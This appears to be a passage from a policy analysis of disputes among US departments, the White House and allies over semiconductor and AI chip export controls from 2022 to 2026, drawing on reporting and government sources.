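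Licensing has caused friction between the departments. Defense Department officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that BIS had removed conditions agreed on by the Operating Committee from seven licenses, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). BIS acknowledged doing so for five of them and said the conditions were repetitive or did not apply. Officials from the reviewing departments also said they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information at that stage. These complaints show distrust between the departments, but they don't show that the departments disagreed about the text of any chip rule.

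Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore block a removal, but it can block an addition only by winning an appeal. The committee's final decision counts as clearance by every member department, including any that voted against it. So a department could have been outvoted on any of the 140 names that BIS listed in December 2024, while the rule BIS issued the same day would normally have needed all four departments' agreement.

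Only Commerce can write export control rules, as *Congressman Baird’s Legislation to Increase Interagency Collaboration on Export Decisions*, from Jim Baird's office, points out. Other departments can hold up a rule but not start one. Baird, a Republican congressman from Indiana, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to let State, Defense or Energy send a proposed rule to the Export Administration Review Board, which would normally vote within 30 days. If a majority approved, Commerce would have to begin the rulemaking. The arrangement would expire after three years.

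### 2022: how far to go, and whether to wait for allies

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the departments agreed in 2021 and 2022 that controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go. The NSC staff, the Pentagon, State and Energy were on one side, and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury were on the other, with the Treasury the most vocal.

Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the United States did. In their view, continuing to sell it American chips would give Washington some leverage, while cutting it off would lead it to build its own chip industry, and it might end up about as capable and less dependent. The NSC staff believed AI capabilities grew so quickly with computing power that small early restrictions would have large effects later. President Biden's team also argued that China was already trying to replace foreign technology,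 so selling it chips would not keep it dependent for long.

Biden sided with the NSC staff, and the published rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips, partly to make it harder for China to replace what it could no longer buy. The cautious side still had some influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the internal debate and industry lobbying slowed the decision and led to a more careful rollout, with officials planning to update the controls each year. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden had instructed his team to be "surgical". The rule left China free to make older kinds of chips.

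BIS normally needs the agreement of four departments before a posting, and the Treasury is not one of them. If OIRA never circulated the October 2022 rule for comment, the Treasury may have had to rely on NSC meetings and direct appeals to the White House.

Commerce may not have been united. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS and had spent much of his career at the Pentagon, said three weeks after the 2022 rule came out that nobody had ever told him to balance controls against trade. He said Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told him to protect national security (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). Estevez was defending the rule in public and had little reason to air internal arguments, but he spoke on the record, while much of the evidence for Commerce's reluctance comes from unnamed officials.

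The two histories also differ on the delay. The Carnegie Endowment says that an initial plan was ready by late 2021 and that high-level deliberation held it up until October 2022. The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off by early 2022, and attributes the delay more to slow talks with Japan and the Netherlands, where major makers of chip equipment are based. If both are right, the departments had settled the main question months before BIS released the rule. Officials told both publications that China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 helped bring the decision forward.

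BIS began restricting sales before it issued the rule. In late August it sent Nvidia a private letter saying the company needed a license to sell its two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without publishing a rule.

The dispute over acting before allies did was mainly with foreign governments and companies. The Wire China attributes the decision to the White House, which wanted to move before Chinese companies could acquire H100s, and names no department that wanted to wait. Estevez called the rule a "down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear some of the cost. He added, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it."

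BIS limited the damage to American toolmakers by choosing which equipment to control. The new controls covered tools made only in the United States, according to a briefing by BIS (2022), so foreign competitors could not immediately take over the sales. Estevez put the number of these tools at about 11. He conceded that Dutch and Japanese companies could develop equivalents in time, but said he expected an agreement with their governments before then.

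The Semiconductor Industry Association was less confident and complained that allies were not yet "on board" (McGarry, 2022, *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says*). US officials said that some allies wanted similar controls but feared Chinese retaliation, according to the NZ Herald. The Wire China describes Dutch and Japanese officials as initially reluctant, though by the end of January 2023 both governments had agreed to follow.

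### 2023: which chips to ban

After the first rule, Nvidia designed two modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, that the controls did not cover. Four former officials told The Wire China that officials then argued for months about where to set the new performance threshold. One person said Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea.

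The claim about Commerce's proposal comes only from that one anonymous source, and Raimondo did not respond to the publication's request for comment. The published rule is consistent with the claim, since it banned sales of both the A800 and the H800 to China. The same source said Raimondo favored extending the controls to more countries, so she was not against tightening in general.

The departments argued for months, but OIRA's review lasted only about six days, so most of the argument must have happened outside it. The departments had almost certainly chosen the threshold, or come close to doing so, before BIS submitted the chip rule. No public evidence connects the changes made during the review to this dispute.

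The Republican chairs of two House committees, Michael McCaul (Foreign Affairs) and Mike Gallagher (the select committee on China), blamed BIS for the wait. On 6 October 2023, with the equipment rule already under review, they complained to National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan about BIS's "failure to update and enforce" the 2022 controls (McCaul and Gallagher 2023). They cited recent advances by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as a sign that BIS was not following White House policy. SMIC's advances do not show which department had held up the new rules, though they might show that the controls had gaps.

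In December McCaul published a longer report on BIS, accusing the bureau of too often putting the commercial interests of single companies before national security. The report drew extensively on the work of Stephen Coonen, a former export control official at the Defense Department, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. McCaul's report is evidence of how critics on the security side saw BIS, but not a neutral account of the dispute.

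Companies lobbied throughout. One NSC official called the campaign by chipmakers such as Nvidia "scorched-earth", according to the Carnegie Endowment. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia had wanted no line at all, and might have had more influence over where the line was drawn if it had taken a different approach. Commerce's reported proposal would have suited Nvidia, but this does not show that Nvidia's lobbying produced it.

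Sources differ on how equipment makers viewed the controls. The Carnegie Endowment says they were generally more supportive than chipmakers were. The Wire China says the three largest American equipment makers sent Congress and federal agencies many letters arguing that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The companies could have held both positions if they mainly wanted those rivals to face the same rules.

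### 2024: exemptions for allies

The best-documented disagreements behind the December 2024 rule were with allies. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands differed over which Chinese companies and which tools to restrict, and over whether their citizens could service machines already in China. The Wire China reports that the American rules were stricter on every point. Raimondo led the effort to press the other two governments for tighter controls. Both later tightened their controls, but by less than Washington wanted.

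The published rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new controls on foreign-made equipment. Estevez had said in October 2022 that countries with similar controls of their own could be exempted. The exemption left the United States dependent on the Japanese and Dutch governments to restrict their own companies' sales.

BIS has also made allowances for an ally's companies outside the text of a rule. In October 2023 it extended authorizations that let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying certain controlled equipment to their factories in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023).

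There is much less evidence of disputes between departments for 2024 than for the earlier rounds. The Wire China and the Carnegie Endowment cover this round only briefly, and neither describes how the departments divided over the exemptions or which Chinese plants to put on the Entity List. The regulation on the End-User Review Committee does not require it to publish its votes, so the list of 140 names does not show whether any department objected.

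In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra named tighter controls on equipment components and on servicing as the next steps, which is one clue to what the NSC staff still wanted. He did not say in that passage whether another department had blocked them earlier.

### The draft withdrawn in March 2026

A rule can still fail after it reaches OIRA. On 26 February 2026, OIRA announced that it had received a BIS rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS had been working on a replacement for the AI diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In June 2025, a BIS official said of the replacement's scope that "there's a lot of people discussing it", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still Discussing Replacement for AI Diffusion Seeing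 Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025).

A source told Axios (*Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*) that the draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version. It would have required foreign buyers to get US licenses for AI chips, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0". The draft had left Commerce, which requires Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature. Yet a senior White House official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". Another official called it a "very, very early set of ideas", although it was the sixth version and had already gone to OIRA.

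The source also said that OMB had until the following Thursday, apparently 12 March, to return the results of the interagency review. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that OMB's website changed on Friday 13 March to show, without explanation, that the review had ended and the rule had been withdrawn. An administration official said the discussions had been preliminary. *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* reports that a former official told Reuters the withdrawal probably reflected conflicting views within the administration about how to achieve global AI dominance.

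All of these explanations come from unnamed people, none of whom said who made the decision. The White House's objection is the most likely cause, because an official voiced it while the review was still under way. It is less clear whether State, Defense or Energy also objected.

The case weakens the assumption that a posting means a rule is nearly ready. The White House may have overruled the four departments after they agreed, or Commerce may have submitted the draft without the others' agreement. The second explanation is more plausible than it would have been in 2023, because the administration had since closed the NSC's technology directorate. Liza Tobin, a former NSC official, told The Wire China in 2025 that the council's role as a "balanced counsellor" was either not functioning or severely under-resourced.

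It is unclear whether BIS has since sent OIRA a successor. The vaguely titled "Change to the EAR" that OIRA received in September 2026 could be one.
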